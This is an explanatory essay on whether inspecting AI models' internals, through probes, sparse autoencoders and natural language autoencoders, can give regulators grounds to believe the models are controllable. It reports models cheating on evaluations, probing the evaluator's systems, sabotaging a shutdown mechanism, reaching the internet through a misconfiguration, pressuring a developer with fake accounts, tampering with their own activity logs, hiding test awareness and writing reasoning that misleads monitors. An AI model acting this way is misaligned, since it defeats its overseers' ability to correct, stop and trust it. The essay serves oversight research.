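# Can Inspecting the Internals of AI Models Show Regulators and the Public That the Models Are Controllable?

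## What does it mean to inspect a model's internals, and what would count as grounds for confidence?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in human terms, what happens inside an AI model as it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. It began as basic science, but companies that build the most capable models now also use it to look for faults in them. The results could also serve as evidence. If researchers look inside a model and find nothing wrong, a regulator or an ordinary citizen might have some reason to believe that people can keep the model under control. The strength of that reason depends on what the inspection involves and what "under control" means.

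### Weights, activations and layers

The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the process that trains such a model, but they don't write the rules by which it answers. In training, the model predicts the next word across trillions of words of text, and the process adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions improve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker, Anthropic, explains that programmers do not write in a language model's reasons for preferring one word to another, as they would write a tipping feature into a food delivery app.

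A model given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), a primer for policymakers, compares each list to an arrow whose direction represents a meaning and whose length represents how strongly that meaning applies. The arrow for "France" is close to the one for "Paris" and far from the one for "gun".

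The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between positions, so the list for "is" can take in information from "Dallas" and "capital". Another component, made up of units called neurons, then reworks the list at each position separately. Both components use the weights, which stay the same from one sentence to the next. The intermediate numbers they produce, called activations, change with every sentence. After the last layer, the model uses the final list to score every token it could produce next, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

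A model's internals are its weights and activations. Inspecting them means examining these numbers, or changing some of them and seeing what happens to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did both with the Dallas sentence on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They wanted to know whether the model gets to Austin by way of Texas or has memorised the answer. They found a pattern of activity for Texas on the path from Dallas to Austin, and also a direct shortcut that bypassed it. When they suppressed the Texas pattern and activated one for California, which they had located with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

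This result is unusually tidy. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. They found the patterns through a more readable stand-in model that copies the original imperfectly, so they needed to check them by making the swap in the real model. Anthropic did all of this work on its own model. Outsiders can try the method on a model whose weights they have, but they cannot repeat the Dallas experiment without Haiku's weights.

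A company has all of its model's numbers on its computers, but they are hard to interpret. Studying the neurons one at a time to see what each responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons.

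In a toy example, a layer with two neurons stores three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart on a plane. The first neuron reads 1 for one concept and −1/2 for each of the other two, so anyone who watches only that neuron sees a mix of all three. If later layers ignore negative readings along each concept's direction, they can still recover any concept that appears alone. The signal blurs only when two appear together, so rare concepts can share neurons with little loss. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. By April 2025, Anthropic had identified about 30 million in a medium-sized model.

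*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, still classes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons could respond to unrelated things for other reasons. Untangling the concepts would also not be enough to understand a model, because the model may use them in ways no person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do a simple kind of addition using Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Researchers worked out its method only afterwards.

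### Written reasoning and kinds of access

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. This text is output, produced token by token like the answer, so reading it is not the same as inspecting the internals. In the Dallas experiment, the Texas step took place in the activations and never appeared as text.

Written reasoning is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends reading it for signs of intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the second concern. The researchers measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how far models can control what they write. Better base models reason more without writing, and reinforcement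 learning, which is training by reward, can increase control over the text. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

What an outsider can examine depends on the kind of access they have. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the freedom to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access, which they treat separately, covers the company's documents, training data and internal test results, none of which anyone could find by examining the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence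 about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit because nobody can try every possible input, and ordinary tests can miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers.

### Four claims inside the word "controllable"

"Controllable" is too loose a word to test. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, people must both know that a system is doing what they intend and be able to intervene when it is not. When assessing evidence, it helps to split the word further into four claims, any of which could be false while the others were true.

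1. The model keeps to the limits its operators set.
2. The operators can stop it and correct it.
3. It has no hidden aim.
4. It behaves the same when nothing suggests that anyone is watching.

A breach of limits usually leaves traces in the logs, so outsiders can test for it without seeing any internals. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute did so with five leading models, at 475 runs each. The institute counted any step outside the bounds of the task or against a stated rule as cheating. All five models cheated, and often their written reasoning did not mention it. In one test, which had no solution because the institute had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The institute does not think that the models were trying to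 deceive anyone, but it said that the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure. So whether a model keeps to its limits depends partly on its weights and partly on the barriers people build around it. One breach refutes the claim that a model keeps to its limits, but no number of clean runs can establish that claim for situations nobody tested. Understanding the mechanism might help in those situations.

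Stopping a model, too, depends on both the model and the company that runs it. Fortune (2025) reported that Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous capabilities, said in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. That finding concerns the model. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident from September 2026 that also involved the company's systems and staff. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. By OpenAI's own figures, its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Even a perfect reading of the model's activations would not have shown the misconfigured network, the alarm or the person on duty.

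Correction depends more on the internals, because retraining may stop the unwanted behaviour from appearing in tests while leaving its cause in the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can change the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

The case for inspecting a model's internals is strongest when the concern is hidden aims. Amodei compares questioning a model about deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may teach you something, but you would not rely on it. The AI Security Institute says, more cautiously, that white-box methods might work even on a model that can lie convincingly. Yet much of the evidence about hidden aims comes from outside the model's internals. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, assess whether its models could covertly work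 against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will check: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in use inside the company, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Training records bear on whether subversion was rewarded, and logs on whether anyone has seen it. Only the claim about monitors might depend on the internals, and even then a monitor may be reading the model's written reasoning instead.

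The fourth claim, about behaviour when unwatched, is hard to test from outside because testing a model involves watching it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports figures from an Anthropic tool that turns activations into text descriptions. Signs of such recognition appeared in 26% of transcripts from one software benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. If the tool is right, behaviour on benchmarks is an unreliable guide to behaviour in use, though recognition alone does not prove that the behaviour changes. An evaluator could check by suppressing the recognition and observing what the model does, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, but this requires white-box access.

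Day-to-day monitoring can combine inspection of a model's internals with review of its text and actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a four-layer monitoring system. The first layer uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. AI reviewers then examine the model's text and actions, and the system can call in human responders. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewers, so control over some of the company's most sensitive work relies on text, logs and staff.

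### Trust, and grounds for it

In August 2026 Amodei conceded that the public does not trust AI. People worry that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). A company could respond by changing what people believe or by giving them evidence, and it can easily do one without the other. Trust here is the belief that the model is controllable, and grounds for trust are evidence that would probably have looked different if the model were not controllable. A good advertising campaign can produce trust without grounds, and a sound technical report may provide grounds but fail to produce trust because nobody outside the field can follow it.

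A standard way to measure how strongly evidence supports a claim is to divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence should barely change anyone's confidence in the claim. The AI Security Institute's cheating tests allow a rough calculation. When the institute asked models about their cheating, the models named it and called it wrong less than half the time. The probability of hearing no confession is therefore more than one half if a run involved cheating and at most 1 if it was honest, so the ratio is below 2. Someone who started at even odds that a run was honest should end up at less than two to one after hearing no confession. The same calculation applies to a clean reading of a model's internals, and it requires an estimate of how often the tool would give a clean reading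 for a model that did have a hidden aim.

Evidence from outside a model's internals can also pass this test. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor warned in VentureBeat against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its insides. Confidence in most technologies comes from seeing them work reliably under real conditions. That seems to be a good basis for judging whether a model keeps to limits and can be stopped, since those failures tend to show. It is a weaker basis for ruling out a hidden aim, since a model with one might work reliably for a long time.

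Different people also need different evidence. To make and defend a decision, such as whether a company may release a model, a regulator needs a definite claim, an error rate and a view of how much error to accept. The tools can at best supply the error rate. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not from seismologists. Regulators also often lack the information they need to decide well, as Amodei wrote in June 2026.

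An expert outsider, such as an academic or a professional auditor, needs the means to prove the claim wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly meet this need. Apollo will publish its limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

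More detail about activations gives a member of the public almost no further grounds for confidence. The UK government publishes a plain summary of the AI Security Institute's findings, partly to build trust. Readers who cannot check the findings have grounds for believing such a summary only if its publishers would have reported bad results as readily as good ones. To judge that, they can look at who pays the checkers, whether the checkers are free to publish bad news, and whether they ever have. The institute has published bad news, reporting that every model it tested for cheating cheated and that one of them targeted the institute's own systems.

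## Why might even a partial view of the internals support oversight and trust?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued for inspection by comparing it to medical scanning. A doctor uses an MRI scan to find a disease, prescribes a drug, then scans the patient again to see whether the drug is working. Amodei wanted developers to do the same with AI models. A "brain scan" would have a high probability of catching a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass the model's safety rules. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again.

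No such scanner existed. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei himself was only willing to bet on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also thought that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scanner was ready. Since nobody could say what a compulsory scan should consist of, he opposed mandating one. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. (He has since gone much further, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports his call for mandatory outside testing.)

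Amodei has a stake in all this. Anthropic made interpretability central to its plans from the start, and he says in the essay that the company will try to turn it into a "unique advantage" in industries that have to explain their decisions. A disclosure rule that shows who does the most interpretability would probably flatter Anthropic. His argument could still be right, but it is worth taking apart and checking against evidence from people who don't work for him. In its supporters' terms it goes roughly like this:

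1. Tests of behaviour can mislead when a model recognises that it is in a test.
2. The reasoning a model writes out is becoming a weaker guide to what it is doing.
3. A model would find it harder to stage its internals than its words and actions.
4. Direct evidence of a hidden aim could persuade people whom theory leaves unmoved.
5. A view of only part of the internals is enough to bring some of these benefits.

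### Models that recognise a test

The AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic launched it in November 2026. In one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. That leaves testers only 4% of runs from which to judge how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

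*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure, from a model's internals, whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested rather than only considering it. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's sense of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models. These scores are one AI system's judgements about another, made inside the company that built both. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude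 may notice tests but should behave the same regardless, so a model could notice every test and still be controllable.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect roughly the opposite, that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is grading it. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the tests gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour but still gave some indication of which models were safer.

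A dispute from the autumn of 2026 shows that observing a model's behaviour can leave its cause unclear. During a security test by the AI Security Institute, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether training had improved the newer models or those models had detected that they were being evaluated. Anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models needs to know which explanation is right, and repeating the same test won't show that.

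One could accept all of this without inspecting a model's internals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. It recommends relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. That seems sensible for failures that show up in use, but it helps less with a model that has a reason to behave well for months.

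### Written reasoning as evidence

When a model's behaviour is ambiguous, the easiest next step is to read the model's written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI reviewers that do this automatically, such as OpenAI's, are now typical.

The reasoning that models write out is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey may have a motive to emphasize this, because his team studies model internals and its work matters more if reading the text fails. But OpenAI has no obvious motive to call its own product harder to supervise, and 凤凰网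 reports a similar admission from Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the reader. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real developer. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that took the reasoning at face value would have found an innocent explanation. Anthropic reports, in its assessment of the same model, that its interpretability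 analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This finding is general and does not explain the attack on the developer, but it suggests that reading activations could reveal such awareness even when the written reasoning excuses the action.

Weaker evidence is still useful. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity, and according to 凤凰网 they described this openly in their written reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

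### Are the internals harder to stage?

The argument is mostly one of principle. A model can adjust its written reasoning to its audience. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Activations are different because they are the internal numbers the model uses to compute its output. If a model is carrying out a concealed plan, some activations have to represent that plan for it to affect what the model does. To hide the plan, the model would have to keep using it without representing it in any activations that researchers know how to read.

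That is a real obstacle, but a model could get around it without any cunning, since its plan may be present in a form nobody recognises. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Robert Wiblin raised the possibility that researchers learn the signature of deception in one generation of models and then find that the next generation has a different one.

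Researchers can also misread what they see. Nanda gives the example of a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work suggested that it had only overpowered the old fact. If someone told the model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it answered "Rome".

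Amodei's medical comparison can also mislead, because retraining can adapt a model to the scan, whereas patients don't adapt to MRI machines. If developers scan a model, retrain it and scan again until the result is clean, they may remove the fault, or they may end up with a model whose fault the scan misses.

A harder problem is that inspecting a model during a test shows only its activations during that test. A model disposed to misbehave only when it thinks nobody is watching may not form a bad plan during the test, leaving nothing for inspectors to find. Inspectors can instead look for signs that the model recognizes the test, and they may be able to suppress that recognition. The third premise therefore holds in a modest form. Internals are probably harder to fake than text, but this advantage shrinks if developers train against the readings or if the model has not yet formed a plan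 to hide.

### Catching a model red-handed

Amodei thinks the opacity of AI models has polarised the debate about AI risk. Some people find the theoretical arguments for deceit and power-seeking thoroughly convincing, others find them laughable, and he says he can sympathise with both. By April 2025, experiments had shown models lying under somewhat artificial training, but the debate still lacked a real-world case in which someone caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts.

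The evidence since then has been less dramatic than the discovery of a hidden aim. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic investigated Mythos Preview's bad behaviour and was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying to solve a user's task by unwanted means. The article points out that this is not much comfort. A far more powerful model with the same habit, told to solve the climate crisis, might consider getting rid of the people who cause it. Even so, this case might not persuade a sceptic who wants proof of secret ambitions.

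Persuading policymakers doesn't always require a view of the internals either. Anthropic relied on behaviour alone when it put models into an invented scenario in which some of them resorted to blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make an impression. The remark also gives policymakers a reason to be wary, because a company that designs a demonstration for its effect may do the same with a picture of a model's activations.

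Nanda has a better version of the persuasion argument, based on a false alarm. Models in a shutdown test had interfered with the script that would turn them off, which looked like self-preservation. His team read the written reasoning and found that the model was confused. It reasoned that it couldn't finish its set of maths problems if it were turned off, or it guessed that the odd shutdown script was the real puzzle. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, resistance fell to zero. It also allowed the shutdown when they said they would delete it and install a better model.

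Nanda told Wiblin that he wants decision-makers to hear from his team when a demonstration isn't scary, so that they will believe the team when one is. That seems right, since investigators are more convincing if they don't always raise an alarm. But in this case the methods that worked were careful prompts and plain reading, which Nanda admitted was slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques.

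### The retreat from full understanding

None of this evidence came from a complete account of how a model works, because nobody has one. Researchers can name only a small share of the concepts a model uses, and their names for them are approximate and sometimes wrong. People outside the company that built the model know even less, since they mostly see what the company publishes.

The field began with higher hopes, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they faded. In 2023 researchers found that combinations of neurons matched human concepts better than single neurons did, and in a toy model of 512 neurons they found one that seemed to stand for God. By 2024 and 2025 methods that had worked on toy models were failing on real ones. Teams mapping the same model got different maps. A combination labelled "God" might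 respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to unrelated text. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection.

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on the leading mapping technique, the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to break activations down into cleaner concepts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* he says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. By July 2025, three months after Amodei's essay, he had told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. He had gone from seeing a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal", and he no longer expected inspection to be highly reliable. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced that the Google DeepMind team had given up on ambitious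 reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safety.

Anthropic's team took longer to change its priorities. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, he wrote, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons have more to do with the need for this work than with any failure of the earlier approach. Models had attacked real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody needed to find out why. The new programme is different from the one that was supposed to produce a general-purpose scanner by 2027.

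Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. With modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

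If that holds for today's largest models, the partial view could become much more complete. Nanda objects that labelled neurons still don't give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could together be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately silly, but it is hard to see how a list of what each neuron means on its own would rule out such a plan.

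### What an incomplete view can do

An MRI scan doesn't explain how the brain works, and it finds tumours anyway. Defenders of partial inspection rely on much the same point. To show that a particular fault exists, a researcher needs to understand one mechanism well enough to change it and predict the result. The unread remainder of the model doesn't undo the finding. (A clean result is another matter, because there the unread remainder is exactly where the trouble might be.)

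Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a test of misaligned behaviour, but when Lindsey's team subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with recognising a test, the score rose to 8%. To do this, they needed to find only one direction among the model's activations, not map the whole model. Changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so 8% may not be the true rate in ordinary use, but the original 0% no longer looks reassuring. Testers can also learn from such findings what to fix, which in this case is how realistic their tests are.

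Incomplete tools may be best suited to explaining incidents, because the investigator starts from a known failure, can replay it with details changed, and has a narrow question to answer. Lindsey says that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision, and he counts clear public explanation as part of the work. The weakness is that Anthropic investigates its own models, and an outside body that studied the attack on the software developer reached a different view of why later models had improved.

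Nanda's "Swiss cheese" model holds that every safeguard has holes, so several should be used together. In his view, finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. How much it helps depends on whether the safeguards miss different models. Suppose, for illustration, that behaviour tests, monitoring of written reasoning and inspection of internals each miss 30% of dangerous models. If the misses are unrelated, all three together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But a model that recognises a test may both behave well and write innocent reasoning. If the first two methods always fail on the same models, together they still miss 30%. Adding inspection cuts that to 9% if its misses are unrelated to theirs, but leaves it at 30% if it misses the same models. A crude tool that fails on different models can therefore be more useful than a refined one that fails on the same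 ones, and the case for a partial view depends heavily on internals being harder to fake than behaviour or written reasoning.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, presents interpretability as a way to deploy AI in high-stakes work with "justified confidence". It cites a warning from a 2021 national security commission that if AI systems prove unreliable, leaders won't adopt them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. The memo recommends that the federal government fund interpretability research, sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, and prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI. It acknowledges that the field has sceptics and that a safety strategy needs other components too.

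The purchasing preference is the weakest of these proposals. It requires ranking systems by how interpretable they are. FAS concedes that such a ranking is currently hard to define, and doubts that company disclosures would be enough to build one. Until a ranking exists, an agency following the advice might reward whichever company publishes the most about its models' internals. The FAS memo's proposals also require more from a partial view than Nanda's or Lindsey's goals do. Nanda and Lindsey want to catch faults and explain failures, and an incomplete tool can be good enough for that. But an agency that wants to use a model in military or intelligence work needs to know what it means when the tool finds nothing.

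## How do the tools for reading a model's internals work?

Readers need to know what a tool measures and how it goes wrong to judge how much weight to give an empty result. The tools below all turn activations into something a person can use, such as a score, a paragraph of text or a list of words. How far to trust the result depends heavily on whether it is correlational or causal. A correlational result shows that a pattern in the activations tends to appear along with some concept. A causal result requires changing the pattern and checking that the output changes as predicted, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

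### Probes

The cheapest tool is the probe, which Astral Codex Ten calls "the dumbest possible technique" and explains with an imaginary model that has three neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and find that its activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose that for other texts they average (0.2, 0.4, 0.35). A linear probe gives any new activation *a* a score:

score = w·a + b

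Here *w* is a list of multipliers, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A simple way to get *w* is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives (0.6, −0.4, 0). Setting *b* to −0.22 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. A new activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.9) then scores 0.42 − 0.04 + 0 − 0.22 = 0.16, which is above zero, so the probe's output is "cat". An activation of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) scores −0.16, so the output is "no cat". The third neuron doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for both kinds of text.

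Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers usually set *w* and *b* with a fitting procedure, but the arithmetic is the same. For a lie detector, they replace the cat texts with examples of the model lying and the other texts with examples of it being honest. Raising *b* catches more lies but also flags more honest statements, so readers can learn little from a claim that a probe "found nothing" unless they know what *b* was.

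A probe's main weak point is the set of examples used to train it. If researchers collected examples of lying by asking the model to play a con artist, the probe may have learned to recognise con artists instead of lies. It would do very well on more examples of the same kind but might miss a mundane lie about a spreadsheet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, notes that a probe can also pick up information in the activations that the model doesn't use. Finally, a probe covers only the property that somebody thought to label, so a lie probe gives no warning of sabotage unless the sabotage happens to look like lying.

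### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to do without the labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the hope that each model is a compressed version of a larger, tidier one. A second network might recover the larger model by separating the shared neurons into a set of imaginary neurons that each represent one concept.

The second network takes an activation and converts it into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. It then approximates the original activation by adding up the directions that belong to the few active features. Training penalises the network for inaccurate approximations and for using too many features. Afterwards, a person or an AI model names each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

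These names could mislead, as "God" did. The features' poor record at lie detection isn't very surprising. Investigators who know what they are looking for can label some examples and train a probe to detect it, but those who don't know depend on the list of features happening to include it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator a sparse autoencoder for a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in its own grading system. The autoencoder, trained only on general text, yielded features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the aim that connected them. Earlier investigators had succeeded on the same problem when their autoencoder's training data included the planted documents about those grading errors, but anyone who has those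 documents can search them without an autoencoder.

The usual summary scores for sparse autoencoders often fail to distinguish features that a network has learned from features found in a network with random weights.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool called a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, that describes activations in ordinary sentences. An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, takes a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Anthropic explains that it uses a reconstructor because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but anyone with the original and reconstructed lists of numbers can compare them.

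The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. Software replaces the placeholder's numbers with the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets, just as it would answer any other request. The reconstructor passes these snippets through its own layers, up to the depth that the activation came from, and a final learned adjustment turns the result into a guess. If *h* is the real activation and *ĥ* is the guess, the error is

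‖h − ĥ‖²

which means subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. For a real activation of (0.6, 0.8) and a guess of (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The reconstruction loss is the average of this error over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn it into a score by comparing it with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. Their finished NLAs reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

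Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, because ordinary language models are never given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. So in the first stage, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages that break off partway and write notes on what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce these notes from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the notes. This brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4.

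The next stage trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer generates several descriptions, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Smaller errors give larger rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and descriptions like the last less likely. Training also adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the real activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the readable style it started with.

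The reinforcement learning rewards any text that helps the reconstructor recover the numbers, and it never checks whether the text is true. The two models could, for example, develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage of training, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The researchers tested for subtler codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

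False details are a more ordinary problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA claimed that the text cited a particular chronicle, but it didn't. The reconstructor may still produce nearly the right numbers from a wrong detail on the right subject, so training only weakly penalizes the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were right more often when they described broad themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

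The researchers could make those checks because they had the text. They have no such text for checking claims that the model suspects a test or means to mislead its grader, which are the claims a regulator would care about. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could be reporting what the activation contains or making a good guess about what a model in that position would think. The first stage of training somewhat encourages guessing, and the paper admits that the prompt for the notes "leads the witness".

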